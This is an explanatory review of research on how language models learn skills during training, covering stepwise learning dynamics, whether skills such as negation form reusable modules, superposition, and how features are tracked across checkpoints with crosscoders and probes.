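A model may learn a skill slowly even if the learning begins at a definite moment. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one of which counted ten times as much towards the loss as the other. The lower-weighted task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than about ten times as long as they had expected, and it began improving rapidly just as the network finished learning the other task. They call this the domino effect.

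One explanation for these discrete steps represents each skill as a direction in the space of weights. The explanation depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. One simple optimiser uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. While the network is still learning a common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs, so a rarer skill hardly improves. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient disappears and the rarer skill's gradient determines the signs.

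The researchers summarise this as competition for a limited resource. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn and p_i is its frequency, then

du_i/dt = −η · p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N₀)

where η sets the speed of learning and N₀ stands for wasted resources. With frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05 and little waste, the rare skill gets about 5% of the learning at first and nearly all of it once the other is complete.

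In the simplified model, the domino effect was strong with the optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradients. With plain gradient descent it was absent, and the rare skill's learning time grew in proportion to its rarity. Adam, which most language model developers use, fell in between. The effect also appeared only for the first few skills, and only when frequencies fell steeply from one skill to the next. With a frequency exponent of 1, the learning curves were smoother. Michaud and colleagues' figures for Pythia imply an exponent of about 1.08, so the effect is probably weak in language models, at least for skills as rare as negation.

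Where it does occur, it makes a skill start suddenly but not necessarily rise suddenly. Suppose the second skill starts when the first is complete, and is itself complete after twice as much training as the first needed. Learning the second skill then takes up half of the training to that point. An elbow test would find a clear onset, but the rise would be wide. A skill can also start late because it depends on an earlier one, a case Liu and colleagues examined separately.

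### Stepwise learning in simple networks

The mathematical theory of stepwise learning is older than language models. A saddle point is a place where the loss surface is level but falls away in some directions, like a mountain pass. Training slows down near a saddle and speeds up once it moves downhill. Baldi and Hornik described a series of such points in simple networks in 1989, according to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). In 2021, Jacot and colleagues called training that passes from one saddle to the next "saddle-to-saddle".

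The clearest case is a two-layer linear network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. If a is the strength with which the network has learned a feature and s is the feature's full strength, then, in suitable units of time,

da/dt = 2a · (s − a)

When a is close to zero, it hardly grows, which produces a plateau. Growth then accelerates until a approaches s. Stronger features have a larger s, so the network learns them earlier.

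The equation also shows that the steps look sudden only because the plateaus between them are so long. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without shortening the rise. With s = 1 and a starting strength of 0.01, the network has learned half of the feature at time 2.3, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2. With a starting strength of one hundred-millionth, the halfway point comes at 9.2, but the rise still takes 2.2.

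*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) analyses the whole sequence of plateaus and drops in another simplified network with very small starting weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend the theory to networks with attention in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They argue that a network learns simple solutions first, meaning ones it could express with few neurons or attention heads. That fits the gradual build-up of heads in small models.

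These networks are far removed from large language models. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that experimenters have seen several plateaus in deep nonlinear networks, but that most of the theory for nonlinear networks covers shallow ones. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one has yet proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training. Saddle-to-saddle theory also describes networks that become steadily more complex, but in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the local learning coefficient fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler.

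### Telling discrete units from gradual ones

Gradual learning can produce a sharp drop in the loss on one task, even though such a drop seems to be the best sign of a discrete unit. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment on tasks like those in Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset, where a few input bits determine the answer. The loss stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but a measure of how far the relevant bits stood out from the others had been growing steadily while the loss was flat. So each "jump" in the artificial dataset may also be the visible end of a slow process.

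Michaud and colleagues propose repeating the training runs at each model size to see whether the average loss on an apparently monogenic token falls smoothly. A smooth average wouldn't show that individual runs improve gradually, because runs that jump at different points also have a smooth average. It would be better to look at the separate runs when the average loss has fallen halfway. Some runs should have the full skill and others none of it if the skill is a discrete unit, while most should be about halfway if it is gradual.

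In the artificial dataset, the network had either solved a subtask or not, so the losses formed two groups. Michaud and colleagues found no such division in Pythia's losses across the tokens that need a skill. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which every token needs one quantum, but it is consistent with either a mixture of many small discrete units or a smooth process.

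Negation is a more specific test because it applies to any subject. If a model learned it as a single unit, "not" should begin to shift the logits at the same point in training for birds, capital cities and prime numbers, after adjusting for how well the model knows each subject. If the model learned many overlapping habits, such as avoiding "bird" after "a robin is not a", the shifts should begin at different times. A similar test of copying had mixed results. Pythia solved different copying prompts at different points in training, although it used some of the same attention heads for them.

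## Whether narrow skills are modules that combine into general reasoning

If general reasoning comes from combining modules, a skill such as negation must be a separate part of the network, and the model must be able to use it in problems that also need other skills. Even if a model learned negation as a single unit, one or both of these might not be true.

### Three meanings of "module"

The table lists three versions of the claim that a skill is a module, ordered from modest to very strong, and the kind of evidence needed to support each one when the skill is negation.

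| Claim | Evidence for negation |
|---|---|
| Separate testing: a test can measure the skill apart from others | One model is good at negation and poor at arithmetic, and another model is the reverse |
| Separate components: different parts of the network do the work | Disabling some heads damages negation but not arithmetic, and disabling others does the opposite |
| Reuse: the same component works in new combinations | The heads that handle "not an amphibian" still do so when the model must also translate its answer, even if it never practised the two together |

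Researchers can test a skill separately even if it has no components of its own, just as a mechanic can measure a car's acceleration and fuel consumption separately although one engine produces both. A skill can also have components that the model doesn't reuse in other contexts. For example, one group of attention heads might handle "not" in sentences about animals and another group in sentences about cities. To demonstrate reuse, researchers need to test the model on combinations that are missing from the training text, because it may have memorised those that appeared often.

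There is good evidence that copying has separate components, since disabling the induction heads in small models removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text. The evidence that components are reused is weaker, because different copying prompts shared only about a quarter of their important heads. Laverghetta and Licato found that training on one kind of negation seldom helped with the others, which is evidence against a single component that handles them all.

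### School mathematics, one skill at a time

Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) built *MathCAMPS*, a test of 44 kindergarten to eighth-grade skills from the mathematics curriculum that most American states use. For each skill, a program generates problems from formal rules and computes the answers, and GPT-4 turns them into ordinary language. GPT-4 then translates each problem back into symbols, and the program discards it if the answer has changed. The researchers checked 215 of the surviving problems by hand and judged 210 faithful to the original.

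The results support testing each skill separately. Two small models, Gemma 7B and phi-2, had nearly the same overall score, 62% and 63%. On arithmetic with multi-digit numbers, Gemma scored 94% and phi-2 scored 22%. On comparing fractions, phi-2 scored 90% and Gemma scored 19%. Neither skill can be a requirement for the other, since each model had one without the other. One model did better on every skill in only 23% of all pairs of models. That figure is weaker evidence, because with about 100 problems per skill, chance alone will reverse the order of two similar models on some of the 44 skills.

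Mishra and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. By the end of training, it had reached 30% on only seven of the 44 skills. After 28,000 steps, it did best at adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it had reached 37% on that skill and did about as well on two kinds of first-grade word problem. Some of this improvement came from learning to answer at all, since early checkpoints often just repeated the question.

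Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, reports in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) that the same researchers later found that OLMo checkpoints acquired many skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra. The training text did not follow that order. Pythia fits the pattern only loosely. One of the seven skills on which it reached 30% was evaluating powers, such as squares and cubes, which is a sixth-grade skill. The test includes seven kindergarten and first-grade skills, so Pythia must have stayed below 30% on at least one of them.

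A model might learn skills in the order schools teach them because later skills depend on earlier ones, or because small sums are short and common in text. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the training data. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Mayee Chen and others in which skill A counts as a prerequisite of skill B if training on A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. This is a much better test of dependence than the order in which the two skills appear.

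### Do combinations come after their parts?

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that models learn simple tasks no later than the composite tasks built from them, that different models learn tasks in a similar order, and that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves. They call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis.

The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They included Pythia and OLMo models and two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other with more computer code. The 53 simple tasks include copying, forming plurals, translation, arithmetic and logic. In one of the longest of the 38 composite tasks, the model translates "hello" into French, puts it in capitals and reverses it to give "RUOJNOB".

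For each pair of models, the researchers compared the order in which tasks passed a threshold. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Onset of a task | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First score above 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| First score above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
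| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The first row covers 45 pairs of models and the others cover 36. The agreement is strong with fixed thresholds and much weaker with relative ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading, because a weak model can reach half of its own low best score early without having learned the task. They think a fixed threshold marks when the model can do the computation.

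Another possible explanation is how Liu and colleagues treat tasks that a model never learns. With a fixed threshold, these tasks all tie for last place in the order. If two models failed the same 30 of 91 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, the correlation would still average about 0.69, because the models would agree on which tasks come last. If they failed only the same 12, it would average about 0.34. Liu and colleagues report that composites involving reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training, and 12 of the 38 composites require the model to write a whole word backwards.

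So the correlation of 0.81 probably reflects agreement about which tasks are too hard as well as about timing. In the example with 30 failures, an overall correlation of 0.81 would require a correlation of only about 0.4 among the tasks that both models learned. Relative thresholds mostly avoid this problem, since any task with a score above zero reaches half of its own maximum. But with relative thresholds, fluctuations near chance also register as onsets, so they probably understate the agreement.

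In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before just one part in 19 cases and before both in three, which the researchers call weak and strong inversions, respectively. If the order of a composite and its two parts were random, with no ties, each outcome would occur about a third of the time. The pattern is therefore far from random, although 29% of the cases contradict the hypothesis.

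All three strong inversions involve giving a word's first letter, and the design of the test may explain them. The simple task uses a phrase as input, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", which may be easier. The simple task is therefore not quite a part of the composite, so learning the composite first wouldn't show that the model skipped a step. Liu and colleagues say that the prerequisites reflect how they built the tasks and may not match the operations inside a model.

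If a composite skill appears later than the simple skills, that is also weak evidence that the model reuses them. If the composite needs two skills with independent errors, its accuracy is only 64% when both skills are at 80%, and it passes 80% when both reach about 89%. It would therefore appear late even if both skills improved smoothly. It would also appear late if the model learned it as a separate, harder skill.

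Overall, copying came first, followed by many simple operations on text, picking facts out of a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic tasks and simple world knowledge came next, then multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. Negation is one of the logic tasks, so it falls somewhere in the middle. Its position is uncertain because, with only 12 items, a model that guesses has a fair chance of being assigned an onset. None of the 38 composites contains negation or any other logical operation, so the study doesn't show whether models can combine negation with other skills. The order also doesn't show how sharply accuracy on negation rose.

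### Predicting the learning curve of a combination

To test the third part of their hypothesis, Liu and colleagues computed a function vector for each task, which is an average of a model's internal activity when it does the task correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with vectors similar to the composite's. For "translate from French and capitalise" in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the prediction was off by less than two percentage points on average.

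Across models, the average error was 7–20 points. The predicted curves had nearly the right shape, explaining 68–84% of the variation in accuracy over time. But the method could use other composite tasks, including very similar ones, such as "translate from Spanish and capitalise". When the researchers allowed only simple tasks, the average error rose to 19–32 points. The predicted shape often remained good, because their measure of shape ignores whether a curve is too high or too low throughout.

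A composite's curve therefore resembles those of similar composites more than those of its parts. This could mean that models must learn to chain operations as well as perform them. It could also be a limit of the prediction method, which adds weighted curves and cannot multiply the accuracies of two parts. The researchers also chose which layer to use partly by how well they could rebuild a composite's vector from the vectors of its parts, so the match between the rebuilt and actual vectors is not independent evidence for modules.

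### A theory in which combinations come almost free

If there are 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four of them. No training text could contain more than a tiny share of these combinations, so a model that can handle even a tenth of them must be able to combine skills in ways it has never encountered. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to show that this ability follows from the smooth fall in a model's loss.

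Their theory rests on these assumptions:

1. Understanding a piece of text requires k skills, which some process has drawn at random from a long list.
2. Multiple-choice questions about the text can test that understanding.
3. A model's average error on these questions closely follows its excess loss, which is the part of the loss that a perfect model would not have.
4. Excess loss falls with scale as it has in past experiments, by about half when developers make both the model and its training data ten times larger.

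A model's competence at a skill is the fraction of the time it answers correctly on text that requires that skill. Competence can take any value from 0 to 1, so these skills are not quanta, which a model either has or lacks.

Suppose the model makes mistakes on a share θ of all pieces of text. Those mistakes could be concentrated on a few skills, but because each piece mixes k skills at random, mistakes on one skill also count against many others. Arora and Goyal prove a limit on how unevenly they can be spread. Apart from a share α of the skills, every skill has an error rate of at most βθ, for any α and β that satisfy

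k · θ · D > H(θ)

where

D = αβ · ln(β) + (1 − αβ) · ln((1 − αβ) / (1 − α))

H(θ) = −θ · ln(θ) − (1 − θ) · ln(1 − θ)

To extend this to pairs of skills, they join pieces of text two at a time. A joined piece requires 2k skills, which is the same as k random pairs, and it contains a mistake at most twice as often as a single piece. The guarantee for pairs is therefore the one that single skills would have if the model made twice as many mistakes. With eight skills per piece, the formula gives these upper limits on the error rate for at least 80% of single skills, pairs or sets of four:

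| Pieces of text with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Each row is roughly ten times the scale of the row above. With each increase, the model handles pairs of skills as well as it used to handle single skills, and sets of four as well as it used to handle pairs. Combinations improve later than the individual skills, which agrees with the order that Liu and colleagues found, but they don't need any sudden new ability.

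The theory depends mostly on the assumption that text mixes skills at random, which real text does not do. Writers say that a robin is a bird far more often than they say what a robin is not, so text rarely combines "not" with knowledge of robins in the way a test of negation requires. The theory also assumes that the model is tested on the same kind of text it learned from. Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence does not cover other kinds of text, which may well include unusual negated questions.

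In the table, the guarantee also exempts up to 20% of skills. These can have any error rate, and negation could be among them. The theory also concerns only whether answers are right. A model could meet every limit in the table with or without separate components for each skill, so the result supports the idea that models can combine skills but not that skills are modules.

### Two routes to the same answer

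Finding out whether a model combines two skills requires looking inside it. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 two-step tasks of the form g(f(x)). For instance, a model could find the birth year of a novel's author by going from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to John Boyne and then to 1971. Each prompt contained ten examples and no instructions, so the model had to infer the task.

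Models often failed to combine steps that they could do separately. The researchers took the questions on which a model got each step right and calculated the share on which it got the combination wrong, known as the compositionality gap. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, this gap was between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. For four representative tasks, the gap shrank as models grew:

| Family | Smallest model | Gap | Largest model | Gap |
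|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion parameters | 72% | 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion parameters | 74% | 32 billion parameters | 49% |

The Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion, although the larger model also had further training to follow instructions. Having both skills is not enough for a model to combine them.

Next, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at the questions Llama 3 answered correctly. They translated the model's internal activity at each layer into the words it most favoured, and checked whether the intermediate answer appeared before the final one. Sometimes it did. When asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", the model typically favoured "authentic" in the middle layers and "auténtico" later. On other tasks, such as giving the birth year of a film's director, the model usually reached the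 answer without any detectable trace of the intermediate one, in this case the director's name.

In 82% of cases, the intermediate answer was either among the model's top two words at some layer or never among the top ten, so the split was fairly clean. The researchers call the first route compositional and the second direct. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route. The prominence of the intermediate answer explained 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, so a right answer is poor evidence that the model combined two skills.

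Which route the model took depended on how it represents words. Models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and for some tasks, adding the same list to that of any input gives a list close to that of the right answer. The better this shortcut worked for a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared. This relationship explained 65% of the variation between tasks in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and about the same on average across five models, but the Llama analysis covered only 12 tasks. A model could also hold the director's name in a form that these methods cannot detect. Repeating the analysis with another decoding method and intervening on the model's activity gave similar results, which makes that less likely.

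A model that uses the intermediate answer can't do the combined task until it can do both steps, but a model with a direct route may learn the combined task before either step, as a separate association. Some of the weak inversions that Liu and colleagues found could have arisen this way, though no one has examined which route those checkpoints use.

The opposites task is the closest of the 18 to negation, and the model appeared to combine two skills on nearly every example. But finding an opposite is a much narrower skill than negating. "Bogus" has a fixed opposite, "authentic", but no single word is the opposite of "amphibian" in "an animal that is not an amphibian". A model could also handle some negated phrases by learning to associate "not alive" with "dead", without learning to negate other phrases.

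### Skills that work outside their usual setting

A component that a model can apply in new settings is sometimes called a primitive. If a model has f, g and h as primitives, it should be able to compute f(h(x)) even if it was trained only on g(f(x)). Memorising g(f(x)) as a single association would not help it do this. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives are whichever functions its word representations capture well, including some that a person would see as combinations of simpler functions. They expect a model to generalise better when it composes functions, but they did not test this.

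Function vectors are some of the best evidence that models have primitives. Liu and colleagues summarise two earlier studies, which found that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a single pattern of activity, the function vector. Inserting that pattern into the model can make it do the task without any examples. If the pattern for "give the opposite" works in many different prompts, at least part of the skill is reusable.

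The pattern for opposites may carry only a small part of the skill, because it could serve as a label that selects the task for the rest of the network to do. The computation that finds opposites might still be spread over thousands of neurons and overlap with other skills. To test reuse, researchers could insert the pattern into prompts about a second task and see whether the model does both. They would also need to disable the components involved and check that every combination containing opposites got worse while other combinations did not.

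### Writing out the steps and rewarding right answers

A model that writes "John Boyne" before giving the year doesn't need to hold the intermediate answer internally. Developers train reasoning models to work like this, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two such models with ordinary models of the same generation, allowing up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning:

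| Ordinary model | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

The reasoning models combined known steps more successfully, though still not reliably. It's unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because they could also write down intermediate answers, and OpenAI has published too little about o4-mini to rule out other differences.

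Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at problems that combine skills without teaching it a new skill. Suppose a problem has four steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem 13% of the time. If training makes each step 90% reliable, it solves the problem 66% of the time. The model was already combining the steps, though the improvement looks like a new ability, as it does with answers of several tokens. Before the extra training, it would have solved 94% of such problems at least once if given 20 attempts at each.

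An experiment on this question therefore has to control what the model already knows. The experimenter first teaches it invented operations one at a time, until it is almost perfect at each. The experimenter then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on some pairs of operations, and tests the model on other pairs and longer chains. A comparison model trains by imitating worked answers to the same problems. If only the rewarded model succeeds on the new pairs, and it failed on them before reinforcement learning even with many attempts, then it learned something general about combining skills from the rewards.

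Success would not show whether the model's narrow skills are modules that combine, since the model might apply each operation by writing out its result. That could be adequate reasoning, but the model would be combining the operations in the written text rather than through modules inside the network.

### Where combination fails

Some combinations of skills that look easy to people are hard for models. A literate adult can easily write a word backwards, but in the study by Liu and colleagues, scores on the composite tasks that required this stayed near zero. In the experiments by Khandelwal and Pavlick, dropping a word's last letter and reversing the rest was one of six tasks on which Llama 3 gave too few correct answers to analyse. Models may lack a reliable way to access individual letters, because a token often contains several. If so, the models fail because of a single step, and these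 results are little evidence about whether they can combine skills.

Models show a different weakness on follow-up questions in mathematics. After a model solved a problem, Mishra and colleagues asked it to solve the problem again with one number changed, or to continue from its answer using a new piece of information. These follow-ups need roughly the same mathematics as the original. The table shows how often models got the original question right, and how often they got both it and its follow-ups right. The third column gives the expected rate of getting all three questions right if a model answered the original and two follow-ups independently, each with the same accuracy.

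| Model and skill | Original question | Expected with follow-ups | Actual with follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adding and subtracting fractions | 90% | 73% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, comparing fractions | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| phi-2, multiplying and dividing fractions | 57% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemma 2B, adding and subtracting within 1,000 | 93% | 80% | 26% |

All four models did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. These are each model's worst results, so they exaggerate the usual drop, and newer models probably do better. But they show that a model can have a skill and fail to apply it when a problem takes a less familiar form. For example, when phi-2 had correctly multiplied two fractions and had to multiply the result by a third fraction, it tended to start again with all three, which was harder and usually gave a wrong answer.

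Chaining operations on words is also a limited model of reasoning because the examples in the prompt fix which operations to apply and in what order. Each operation needs only the output of the one before it. In ordinary language, a model has to work out the order from the grammar. "Not all robots can move" and "All robots cannot move" contain nearly the same words, but on the usual reading of the first, "not" applies to "all", while in the second it may apply only to "move".

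Negation also changes how other skills should be applied. After "A man does not own", a model has to infer from animals to dogs, instead of from dogs to animals as usual. Capitalising a word doesn't change how to translate it. A model that can translate but not capitalise only lacks a skill, but a model that can recall facts without being able to negate them can do worse than one that can do neither, as the two parts of NeQA showed.

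Adding negation to the composite tasks would bring them closer to reasoning. A prompt could ask for the Spanish name of an animal that is not an amphibian, and the result could be compared with the same prompt without "not". If "dog" became prominent in the middle layers before "perro", the model would probably be negating first and translating afterwards. Disabling the attention heads that carry "not" in the English task should then remove its effect in Spanish too, but not affect translation. Repeating the test on checkpoints from training would show whether negation begins to work in both languages at once or the model has to learn the combination separately.

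## Overlapping representations, called superposition, and the onset of a skill

A skill may share space in the network with unrelated skills. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, and a feature of the text, such as its language, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and strong activity in one looks like weak activity in others. This interference could affect when in training a skill shows up in the model's answers.

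### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. One of the arrangements they found was a triangle. Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to record whether a phrase is negated, whether it is about amphibians and whether it is in French. It can give each feature a direction of length one, 120 degrees from the others:

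negated = (1, 0)

amphibian = (−1/2, √3/2)

French = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction. A function called a ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The dot product of any two different directions here is −1/2, which is the interference.

| Features present | Readings (negated, amphibian, French) | After the filter |
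|---|---|---|
| Negated | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Negated and amphibian | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The filter recovers a single feature perfectly, but two features come out at half strength and three cancel completely. So the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of phrases, independently of the others, 95% of the phrases with any feature have just one, compared with only 43% if each is present in half of phrases.

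Elhage and colleagues found that their networks overlapped features more when the features were rarer. When all five features were always present, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Negation is an awkward case because "not an amphibian" always combines negation with the thing negated. In the triangle, both would come out at half strength. A trained model would probably represent such features with less overlap, since interference causes more errors when features often occur together.

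### How interference could delay an onset or smooth it out

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about +0.31, so a feature that is present adds a false positive reading to its neighbours. A network can remove this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the filter, but that also removes any real signal weaker than 0.31. A feature that strengthened steadily during training would have no effect on the answer until it passed 0.31, so the behaviour would start later than the representation.

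Interference can also make the onset sharper, depending on where it comes from. Suppose a model marks negated phrases with +n and other phrases with −n along one direction, and n grows steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Overlapping features each add or subtract a fixed amount at random, and the model treats a phrase as negated if the total is above zero. The table shows how often it is right:

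| Signal n | One overlapping feature, adding ±0.5 | 25 overlapping features, each adding ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 98% |

The interference has the same typical size in both columns. With one strong overlapping feature, the model guesses until n passes 0.5 and then makes no mistakes. With 25 weak ones, it improves gradually from the start. In the first case, a probe could detect the signal well before n reaches 0.5, because it can use a direction that the other feature doesn't affect.

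Large models are probably closer to the last column. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the width of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. If a hundred other features were active at strength one, they would together produce interference of about 0.36, and no single feature would contribute much of it.

A skill can even improve while its own signal stays the same. If n stays at 0.3 and training reduces the effect of each of the 25 overlapping features from 0.2 to 0.05, accuracy rises from 66% to 89% without any step that switches negation on.

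Experiments support only part of this picture. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in toy networks. Comparing finished networks trained on different data, they found that whether a network stores a feature this way can change abruptly as the feature becomes rarer or more important. They also saw sudden jumps during training, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* reports transitions in the same kind of network. So features can enter superposition suddenly, at least in toy models, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

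The link between superposition and the onset of a skill is conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to measure the interference along a skill's direction at successive checkpoints of a language model and compare it with the model's answers. No one appears to have done this.

### Following features with a crosscoder

To find out when features form, researchers need to recognise the same feature in different checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each pattern of activity from a few of them. But dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints have no common numbering, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints:

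1. Give every checkpoint the same text and record the activity at one layer for each token.
2. Combine the records for a token x into one list of feature strengths, f(x), most of which are zero.
3. Rebuild the activity of each checkpoint t from that shared list, giving each feature i its own direction d at each checkpoint.
4. Train the crosscoder to keep both the rebuilding error and the use of features low.

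The rebuilt activity is

â_t(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · d_(i,t) + b_t

where b_t is a constant for each checkpoint. If a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, the penalty in the last step shrinks that feature's direction there towards zero. The length of d_(i,t) across checkpoints therefore serves as a learning curve for feature i.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, but the time they took to reach full strength varied considerably. The researchers conclude that some features appear abruptly and others gradually.

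Most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is stronger evidence of persistence than it may seem, because the researchers took 20 of their 32 checkpoints from before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never faded would be present in only 21 of the 32, or 66%.

Features that another language model judged more complex tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variation. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form earlier than induction features, within the first few thousand steps, perhaps because a head can learn to copy long before the model has separate features for the many patterns it copies.

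Ge and colleagues also found that most features turned nearly at right angles to their old directions around step 1,000, then rotated slowly. A probe trained on the finished model could therefore fail on a checkpoint from step 512 even if the information was there.

*Crosscoding Through Time* compares fewer checkpoints but measures whether each feature matters for a task. The researchers trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from billion-parameter Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models. They then estimated how much removing a feature would hurt the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, and divided that effect among the checkpoints. These are some of the shares for Pythia:

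| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words containing "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The letters "man" as a token | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The early features respond to particular pieces of words and the later ones to broader grammatical categories. In OLMo, accuracy on the task mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle layer's activity continued to change up to 3 trillion. This fits gradual improvement better than a sudden change, though the shares don't show how abruptly any feature formed. A feature that matters only at 286 billion tokens could have formed at any point after 4 billion, a span that covers nearly the whole training run.

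### Features that form while the loss is flat

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ten problems with known solutions. Three involved binary numbers (addition, multiplication and a two-stage majority vote), and five involved graphs (breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, topological sorting and minimum spanning trees). The other two were finding the part of a list with the largest sum and choosing as many activities as possible without any overlapping in time.

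On six of the ten tasks, the loss barely improved as compute increased over a wide range, then fell quickly. The researchers saw similar plateaus within single training runs. They trained probes to detect intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition, and compared these probes with probes on a network with random weights. In four of the tasks, some of these results became detectable while the loss was flat or falling slowly. The researchers call them quiet features.

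They then removed features by shifting the activity along the probe's direction until the probe gave both possible values equal probability. As a control, they removed random directions.

| Task | Feature removed | Original loss | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 digits | Carry | almost 0 | 0.031 | almost 0 |
| Addition, 64 digits | Carry | almost 0 | 0.046 | almost 0 |
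| Multiplication, 16 digits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Removing the next digit of the first number made no difference with 16-digit numbers but raised the loss to 0.79 with 32-digit numbers.

The low original losses indicate that the models had solved the task, or nearly solved it, when the features were ablated. The ablations therefore show that most of these features matter at that stage, but not that they did anything during the plateau. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the loss had dropped, perhaps because the models had switched to a different representation. Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this.

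Features can also be quiet without interference. Each digit of a binary sum depends on the two input digits in that column and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. A model that has only the carry does no better than guessing, as in the task with random bits. The carry can therefore stay quiet because the model cannot yet combine it with the two input digits.

### Information a model holds but doesn't express

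A language model can also represent a feature before its readout can use it. The readout is the final step of the computation, which turns the last layer's activity into logits, and the model has to learn it too. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the activity of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at training step 1,000 after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model's readout at that step favoured "is", but the finished model's readout favoured the correct "are" when applied to the same activity.

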